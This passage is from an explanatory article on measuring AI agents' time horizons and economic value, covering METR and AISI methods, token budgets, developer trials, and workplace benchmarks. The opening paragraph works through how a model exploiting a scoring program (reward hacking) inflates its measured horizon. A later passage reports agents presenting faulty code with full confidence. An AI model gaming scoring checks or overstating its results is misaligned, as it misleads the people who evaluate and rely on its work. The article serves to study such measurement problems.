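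The invented model used earlier to explain METR's method had 50 tasks and a 70-minute horizon. Suppose a second model does as well on honest attempts, but also passes ten more of its 60 runs on four-hour tasks and ten more of its 60 runs on 16-hour tasks by exploiting the scoring program. If nobody notices, its fitted horizon is about 129 minutes. Cheating in just 20 of 300 runs nearly doubles the horizon because long tasks have few honest successes and each extra success flattens the curve. The ranking of two models that cheat at different rates can therefore depend on how carefully someone reads the records.

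### Token budgets

In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), AISI tested how a larger token budget affects time horizons on a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks. The 80% horizon of the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget per task increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Comparing one model at the small budget with another at the large one could therefore show a sevenfold gap between equally capable models.

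A small token budget limits performance most on long tasks. Across AISI's cybersecurity tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for one-minute tasks, millions for one-hour tasks and billions for work that takes a person a week. A fixed budget therefore limits the horizon a model can reach. Two models that could both go further with more tokens will have similar measured horizons near that limit, even though the tester gave them the same budget.

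Newer models also make better use of a large budget. With the larger budget, the horizon of one model released within the year before the AISI study rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Its gap to the frontier grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours, but the frontier horizon only went from about 3 times as long to about 3.5 times. Over that year, the trend among leading models was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Earlier in 2026, AISI had reported that extra budget used to bring little benefit because many models got stuck early. Since about November 2025, leading models have been able to use budgets 10 to 50 times larger productively in cybersecurity tests.

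These figures don't apply to every test. METR found that quadrupling Claude Opus 4.5's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon, probably because the original budget of 8 million was enough for most of METR's tasks. AISI also found that on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for example by running the code it has written.

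Testers also have to decide what to count. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) rejects running time as a measure because it mixes the model's speed with delays in the rest of the system, and because several agents working in parallel can use far more computation in an hour than one can. It counts total input and output tokens instead. This works well for comparing two ways of using the same model, but the price per token may be very different for two models. If one costs $2 per million tokens and the other $10, equal budgets of 10 million tokens cost $20 and $100.

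*Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap tools, weights tokens by their typical cost. If a new input token counts as one, an output token counts as two, and a cached input token, which the system has already processed and can reuse, counts as a tenth. A run with 20 million cached tokens, a million new input tokens and a million output tokens therefore uses 5 million, the entire budget. Counting every token equally would give 22 million. Agents reread their own history constantly, so the weighting can decide which of two models runs out of budget first.

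### Equal budgets or each model's best set-up?

The most controlled comparison gives all models the same tools, limits and instructions. *Agent in a Bottle* runs every model in the same scaffold with the same computer, ten hours and 5 million weighted tokens, and lets an agent call only its own model for help. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used one scaffold for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They set budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and added results for a partly different set of models on two cybersecurity tests. Under these conditions, a better scaffold or a bigger budget can't explain why one model beats another.

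Equal conditions may still favour one model. A developer may have trained its model to work with particular tools, and a shared scaffold could suit that model better than others. The settings don't always match either. McFadyen and colleagues ran all their models with high reasoning effort, using the "xhigh" setting for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's. These settings may not represent the same amount of effort. They acknowledge that a shared set-up may not show everything each model can do.

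The alternative is to test each model in its best set-up, as METR tries to do when it chooses a scaffold. This is closer to what a customer wants, since someone who buys Claude has no need to run it in OpenAI's software. But the result then depends on how much work the tester puts into each model. If a team spends two weeks tuning one model and an afternoon tuning another, the difference in their scores partly reflects the tuning. The best set-ups can also differ greatly in price.

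To judge which model is better at a given cost, it is fairer to compare them at equal spending than at equal token counts. For safety questions, a model's highest attainable performance matters more, because someone may spend enough to reach it. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models over a wide range of shared budgets and reporting performance as a curve, which avoids having to choose a single budget. The ranking is reliable if one model is ahead at every budget, but if the curves cross, the better model depends on how much the user is willing to spend.

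Even with a curve, testers must choose whether to give feedback and how to divide the budget. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit an answer repeatedly, and in one version told them whether each answer was right. Repeated attempts improved performance on all five benchmarks. Feedback mattered most on two of them, so the gap between two models could depend on whether the test gives feedback. *Stateless Language Agents* cites a study of coding agents in which several shorter sessions could do better than one long session with the same total number of tokens.

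### Does twice the horizon mean twice the capability?

Suppose testers have done all this properly and found that one model's time horizon is twice another's. Gregory Lewis, a critic cited by Nguyen and Fithian, argued in August 2026 that this still wouldn't show how much more capable the first model is. Measuring that requires a scale with equal intervals, such as Celsius, where a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming from any starting point. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability.

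A time horizon has a real zero and an ordinary unit, but taking it literally as a measure of capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to horizon, the 426 minutes gained in one version update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

To explain the rapid growth, Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task may rise exponentially as it gets harder for them, and that a more able person may take a fixed fraction of the time a less able one does. Steady improvement in a model's ability would then produce exponential growth in its time horizon, and that growth would reflect human working times as much as AI. This explanation fits METR's finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same repairs, since few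 people would call the maintainers 18 times as capable.

The argument mostly doesn't affect rankings. If one model does better than another across a broad set of tasks, it is probably more capable at that kind of work, whatever the right scale is. The argument casts doubt on claims about the size of differences, such as "twice as good", "a bigger leap than last year" or "progress is speeding up".

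One could reply that a time horizon is meaningful even if it doesn't measure capability, because a model whose horizon goes from one hour to two can do longer tasks at the same success rate. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fitted curves don't use the models' release dates, so the exponential trend over time is a finding about the data, not a product of the method. Lewis could accept both points and still object to treating the trend as a measure of how fast AI is improving in general.

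Another reply is that the logarithm of the horizon has nearly equal intervals, at least for METR's tasks. In METR's formula, a model with horizon h has odds of success of (h/t)^β on a task of length t. If β is the same for all models, doubling h multiplies the odds by 2^β on every task. With β = 0.9, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.9, so a 50% success rate becomes 65% and a 90% rate becomes 94%. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated ability scores from the odds of success, without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons on the logarithmic chart.

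A doubling of the horizon means better odds of success on a particular collection of software tasks. The calculation doesn't show how well those odds measure programming ability, let alone intelligence. Even the order of two models can depend on the collection. AISI found that newer models did better than their predecessors on average but worse on 10 to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the suite. A different selection of tasks could therefore shrink a small lead or reverse it.

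### What a fair comparison should report

Someone who publishes a ranking of models by their horizons should give readers:

- the exact version of each model, the provider, the date and the reasoning setting
- the number of different tasks and the number of runs per task, with success rates at each length and not just the fitted horizon
- an interval for the difference or ratio between the models, calculated from the tasks they both attempted
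- horizons for at least two success rates, with a warning if either lies near or beyond the longest tasks
- the source of the human times, including how many are estimates, who the people were and how the analysis treats failed attempts
- the scaffold, the tools, any feedback on answers and the amount of tuning each model received
- the token budget, the way tokens count towards it, the cost per run, the share of runs that reached the limit and, where possible, results at several budgets
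- the number of runs that reviewers rescored for cheating, and the horizon with and without those changes
- for a step test, the prompt, the output cap, the number of correct sums at every length the search tried and whether the models received the same lists

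## What does a longer horizon say about economic value?

### The argument from wages

Employers usually pay people for their time. Sinha and colleagues argue that if an agent's value likewise comes from the length of the tasks it can complete, short-question tests understate the benefits of further investment. Under the horizon formula, a small gain in step accuracy can double the horizon, so an investor who looked only at single-step accuracy might stop funding progress just when each gain was adding more working time than the last.

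Sinha and colleagues write that if task length indicates economic value, continued investment "might be worth the cost". They consider progress on their word-sum task necessary but not sufficient for real work.

Wages are weak evidence that a longer horizon is worth more, because they depend on the total amount of work, not the length of each task. An employer who pays $80 an hour pays $640 for eight hours of work, whether that is one eight-hour job or eight one-hour jobs. An agent with a one-hour horizon could therefore in principle earn as much as one with an eight-hour horizon by doing more jobs.

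A longer horizon still adds value when work can't be divided, as in METR's example of debugging a complex system. It also saves some labour when work can be divided, because somebody has to write the instructions for each piece and collect the result. Suppose each handover takes a person ten minutes. Eight hours of work then requires 80 minutes of handovers if it is divided into one-hour pieces, 40 minutes with two-hour pieces, 20 with four-hour pieces and 10 as a single piece. Each doubling of the horizon saves half as much time as the one before, so the returns diminish for this kind of work.

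### The value of one attempt

A simple model includes what the argument from wages leaves out. The expected value of giving a task to an agent is

$$V = sW - R - C - (1-s)L$$

Here, s is the chance of success and W is the value of the finished task, which is at most what a person would charge for it. R is the cost of running the agent, C is the cost of checking its work, and L is the average harm from a failed attempt, including harm from mistakes the checker misses. A horizon helps estimate s for a task of a given length. The other four quantities depend on the job and prices.

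Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours, and two clients each give it a four-hour task that a person would do for $320. Each attempt costs $20 to run. One client needs a repair to a program that has thorough automatic tests, so checking takes a person six minutes ($8) and a failure does about $10 of harm. The other wants a market forecast. An analyst needs two hours to check it against the sources ($160), and a failure costs $100 on average because some mistakes slip through.

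| | Program repair | Market forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expected worth (50% of $320) | $160 | $160 |
| Running cost | −$20 | −$20 |
| Checking cost | −$8 | −$160 |
| Expected harm | −$5 | −$50 |
| Value of one attempt | $127 | −$70 |

The agent, the horizon and the human wage are the same in both columns. If the second client skips the check and each unnoticed bad forecast costs $400, it still loses $60 on the attempt.

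Setting V to zero gives the success rate at which an attempt breaks even:

$$s = \frac{R + C + L}{W + L}$$

This is about 12% for the repair and 67% for the forecast. On a curve like METR's with a steepness of 0.9, doubling the agent's horizon to eight hours would raise its success rate on four-hour tasks from 50% to 65%. The repair would then be worth $177, and the forecast would still lose $7.

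If a failure can do $10,000 of harm, even the cheaply checked repair needs a 97% success rate, and an agent's horizon at that rate may be a small fraction of its 50% horizon. Conversely, an agent can be valuable on tasks far beyond its 50% horizon. Suppose it finds a proof worth $100,000 in one of every hundred attempts, a proof checker rejects wrong proofs at almost no cost, and each attempt costs $200. An attempt then yields $800 on average, after subtracting its cost.

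Running costs also matter more as tasks get longer. AISI found that agents need billions of tokens for work that takes a person a week. At a hypothetical average price of $1 per million tokens, 3 billion tokens would cost $3,000, while a 40-hour week at $80 an hour costs $3,200. If the agent succeeded half the time, each success would cost $6,000 on average, plus the cost of checking the work.

Economic value can be measured in money, which has equal units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so direct evidence about money or working time avoids a problem that horizons have.

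### Why eight hours on the test isn't a day's work

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, and each affects a different part of the model.

The human times come from people with little context, such as a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project may need far less time, which lowers W. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same repairs. If that ratio applied generally, an eight-hour task on METR's scale would take an insider 27 to 96 minutes. At $80 an hour, it would then be worth $36 to $128 instead of $640. The ratio comes from a few repairs to METR's own software, so the calculation is only an illustration.

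The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, s could be much lower for tasks of the same length.

Finally, METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and have goals that a program can't score. Agents do worse on messy work, so s falls. C rises too, because a person has to do the checking that a scoring program does almost for free in the test.

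How developers train models may widen this gap. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Horizons may therefore grow fastest on work that is already easy to check. Models did worse on METR's judgment tasks from November 2026 than on coding, which fits this pattern.

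### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured how much automatic scoring leaves out. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). When METR reviewed a subset of the submissions by hand, none was ready to merge. The problems included missing tests, bad formatting and poor code quality.

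Code like this can still be useful, since a developer may need less time to finish it than to write it from scratch. But a finished repair and a draft that needs another half-hour of work have different values of W, even though an automatic test gives them the same score.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and METR's estimate of one half allows for this inconsistency. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not respond to comments and try again, so the result fairly describes a first draft but probably underestimates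 an agent that works with a reviewer.

Scientific software can be harder to check. The Decoder describes case studies in which agents modernised research programs. One rewrite ran the main computation 98.6 times faster. But the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and often presented faulty code with full confidence. If clients can't tell from an agent's report which results are doubtful, they have to check all of them.

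### The case against the METR graph

In *Against the METR graph*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, Witkin goes much further than METR's own caveats and argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark, partly because its tasks are unrealistic. In the original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. The figure is out of date, since the study covered models only up to early 2025, but the criticism of the task selection still applies.

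Witkin's other main criticism concerns the human times. Witkin estimates that about three people set the time for each HCAST task, and METR found many of them through its employees' professional networks. METR also paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, but it offered bonuses for speed. On a task that took two hours on average at $75 an hour, the fastest person would have earned an extra $150, as much as for two more hours of work. METR's recordings of 50 attempts are stronger evidence for Witkin's criticism. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit their answers.

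Kwa and colleagues argued that the trend would matter even if all the times were wrong by a factor of ten. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which would delay any given level by about two years at the original rate of growth, or one year at the rate METR found in November 2026. Witkin replies that the errors need not be uniform. If specialists save more time on long tasks than on short ones, growth is slower than the chart shows. About a third of the HCAST task families that Witkin could identify have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

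Later checks address some of these criticisms. When ErnestScribbler treated the human times as uncertain, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although there could still be an error that grows with task length. Leaving out the public tasks made little difference to most models' horizons but shortened Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. One reader of Witkin's article replied that similar trends had appeared outside software and asked for predictions that would show where the trend fails to generalise. Another accepted much of the criticism but thought the steady growth mattered more than the number of minutes. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of METR's authors has also defended the central findings.

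These replies are more convincing about the pace of progress than about economic value. Witkin gives the example of a task that takes METR's testers five hours but would take a specialist one. At $80 an hour, an employer with such a specialist saves $80 by giving the task to an agent, not the $400 that the testers' time would suggest, however steadily the horizon is growing.

### Trials with software developers

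A trial can measure value more directly by comparing how long people take with and without AI. In a study METR published in July 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI tools for, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

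Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, but it had negative value for these developers, at least in time. They knew their projects better than the agent did and accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, so they spent time writing requests and reading code they then threw away.

By early 2026, however, newer models were speeding developers up materially, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In the raw data from the follow-up trial, developers who had taken part in the first study needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers needed an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

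METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks on which they expected it to help most. People's preference for using AI on tasks it can do usually makes it look better than it is, but in this trial it removed those tasks from the data. Many developers also had agents working on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer showed how much they got done. METR now considers this trial design unreliable and is looking for alternatives.

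Value therefore seems to have risen as the horizon grew from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The trials can't show that longer horizons caused the improvement, because the tools and the developers' experience with them changed too.

### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published in November, covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents in their daily work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

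| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If the tasks in each row cluster around its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), a METR-style curve gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's data. The horizons themselves differ far more, with the leading models reaching about 40 hours on METR's new suite. One possible reason is that real research tasks are probably messier than METR's. Also, if OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's code, the difference in speed between insiders and newcomers could explain much of the gap.

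OpenAI cautions that the researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, so part of the improvement since March may have come from them rather than from the models. An agent's success rate can rise without any change in the model as people learn what the agent is good at, and it can fall as they attempt more ambitious tasks.

The figures also leave out tasks that agents completed with help. In an earlier report from September, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Researchers and agents together finish more than the table shows, but each intervention uses a researcher's time. An AI classifier judged whether each task in that report had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. If open-ended work more often ends without a clear outcome, the success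 rates mainly describe work that is easier to check.

The type of work affected success more than a doubling of its length did. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models. In October, moving up one row in task length lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. These success rates don't show which work is more valuable to delegate. An agent that misses a fault in a training run could waste days of computing, while engineers may catch bad serving code in tests.

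Spending has grown faster than success rates. At the list prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work per day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Emberson fits a trend to the company's data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* and finds the same rate of growth. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and part of the increase comes from switching to more expensive models. The spending shows that OpenAI expects agents to be worth a lot, but it doesn't measure what the company got in return.

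OpenAI also asked 101 of its staff what share of their team's staff they would give up to have frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They valued the agents very highly, but nobody had to make the trade, and METR's first trial showed that developers can believe AI is speeding them up while it slows them down. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop".

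### How Claude performs outside the test

When Anthropic measured Claude Code's running times in early 2026, the median was about 45 seconds. Only the longest runs had grown much. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. It rose steadily, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed.

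A longer run doesn't necessarily produce more value, because an agent can spend 45 minutes on the wrong approach. Anthropic's data on its own staff's use of Claude Code are more informative than running time. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If Claude Code succeeds more often with less human help, each attempt should be worth more, unless the cost of checking its work or running it rose as much.

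In January 2026, Anthropic compared success with task length across a wide range of work. Claude read a sample of conversations from November 2025, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether it had succeeded. The success rate fell to 50% at a task length of about 3.5 hours for requests through the API, whose users are mostly businesses, and about 19 hours on Claude.ai. METR's estimate of the 50% task length for Sonnet 4.5 was about two hours.

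Anthropic explains the difference by noting that users can break a task into smaller pieces, correct mistakes as they go, and choose tasks they expect to work. The 19-hour figure therefore describes a person and a model working together, and the person's time is a cost. Selecting tasks this way also makes success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. The Decoder reports that API success fell only from about 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks over five hours. If customers try long tasks only when they expect Claude to manage them, a random five-hour task would have a lower chance of success.

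Anthropic had estimated that widespread use of AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over ten years. It then used the same data to multiply the time saved on each task by the chance of success, and the estimate fell to 1.2 points with data from Claude.ai and 1.0 with data from the API. In the value model, this replaces W with sW. Subtracting the cost of checking and the harm from mistakes would lower the estimate further, while better models would raise it.

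The kind of work people bring to Claude.ai did not become more valuable as horizons grew. Anthropic (2026) sampled use in February 2026, and PPC Land reports that the average wage of the occupations behind the tasks had fallen to $47.90 an hour, from $49.30 in January 2025. In roughly the same period, METR's longest measured horizon went from about one hour to about twelve. The average wage fell mainly because more people were asking simple questions about sports results, the weather and products, so a change in users can lower the average value even as the models improve. On the API, the average wage rose to $50.70. These averages are per hour of the type of work involved, so they wouldn't show whether Claude was doing longer tasks at the same wage.

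Anthropic has also estimated how much of its own research and development Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The estimate weights tasks by human working time, roughly as a payroll would, and few other measures do this. But it relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and leading a task under supervision isn't the same as completing it unaided.

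METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and concluded that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This would be a large return on the agents' work, but the study had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

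### Tests built from paid work

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 use tasks based directly on paid work. For OpenAI's GDPval, professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote tasks based on their jobs. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals compared each model's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of cases, and GPT-5's in 38.8%.

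The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours, and the average was 29 hours. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a total of about $144,000, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average.

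Task length can't explain most of this difference. On a METR-type curve with a steepness of 0.9, a model that succeeds at 39% of seven-hour tasks would succeed at about 29% of 11.5-hour tasks and 15% of 29-hour ones. GPT-5 scored far lower than that. Many of the freelance projects required video, audio or 3D models, while GDPval consists mostly of documents, spreadsheets and slides, with all the needed information attached.

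GDPval scores have since risen together with time horizons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts in 70.9% of comparisons, and in March 2026 it reported 83% for GPT-5.4. Because the tasks stayed the same length, the higher scores show that the models became more valuable for a particular kind of day's work, but not whether they could also do longer projects.

The original GDPval study also calculated how much time a model would save someone who checks its work. An expert took 404 minutes per task on average, GPT-5 under five, and a review of the result 109. If the expert tries the model once, reviews the output and does the whole task by hand when it isn't good enough, the expected time is

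$$T = M + C_t + (1-s)H$$

where M is the model's time, Cₜ the time for the review and H the expert's own time. With GPT-5's success rate of about 39%, this comes to 360 minutes, so the expert works only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. A comparison that ignored reviews and failures would have made GPT-5 about 90 times as fast.

If the other times stay the same, a success rate of 71% makes the expert 1.7 times as fast, and 83% makes the expert 2.2 times as fast. A model that never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take almost two hours. To save more time on these tasks, the expert would need a quicker way to check the work or enough confidence in the model to check less of it.
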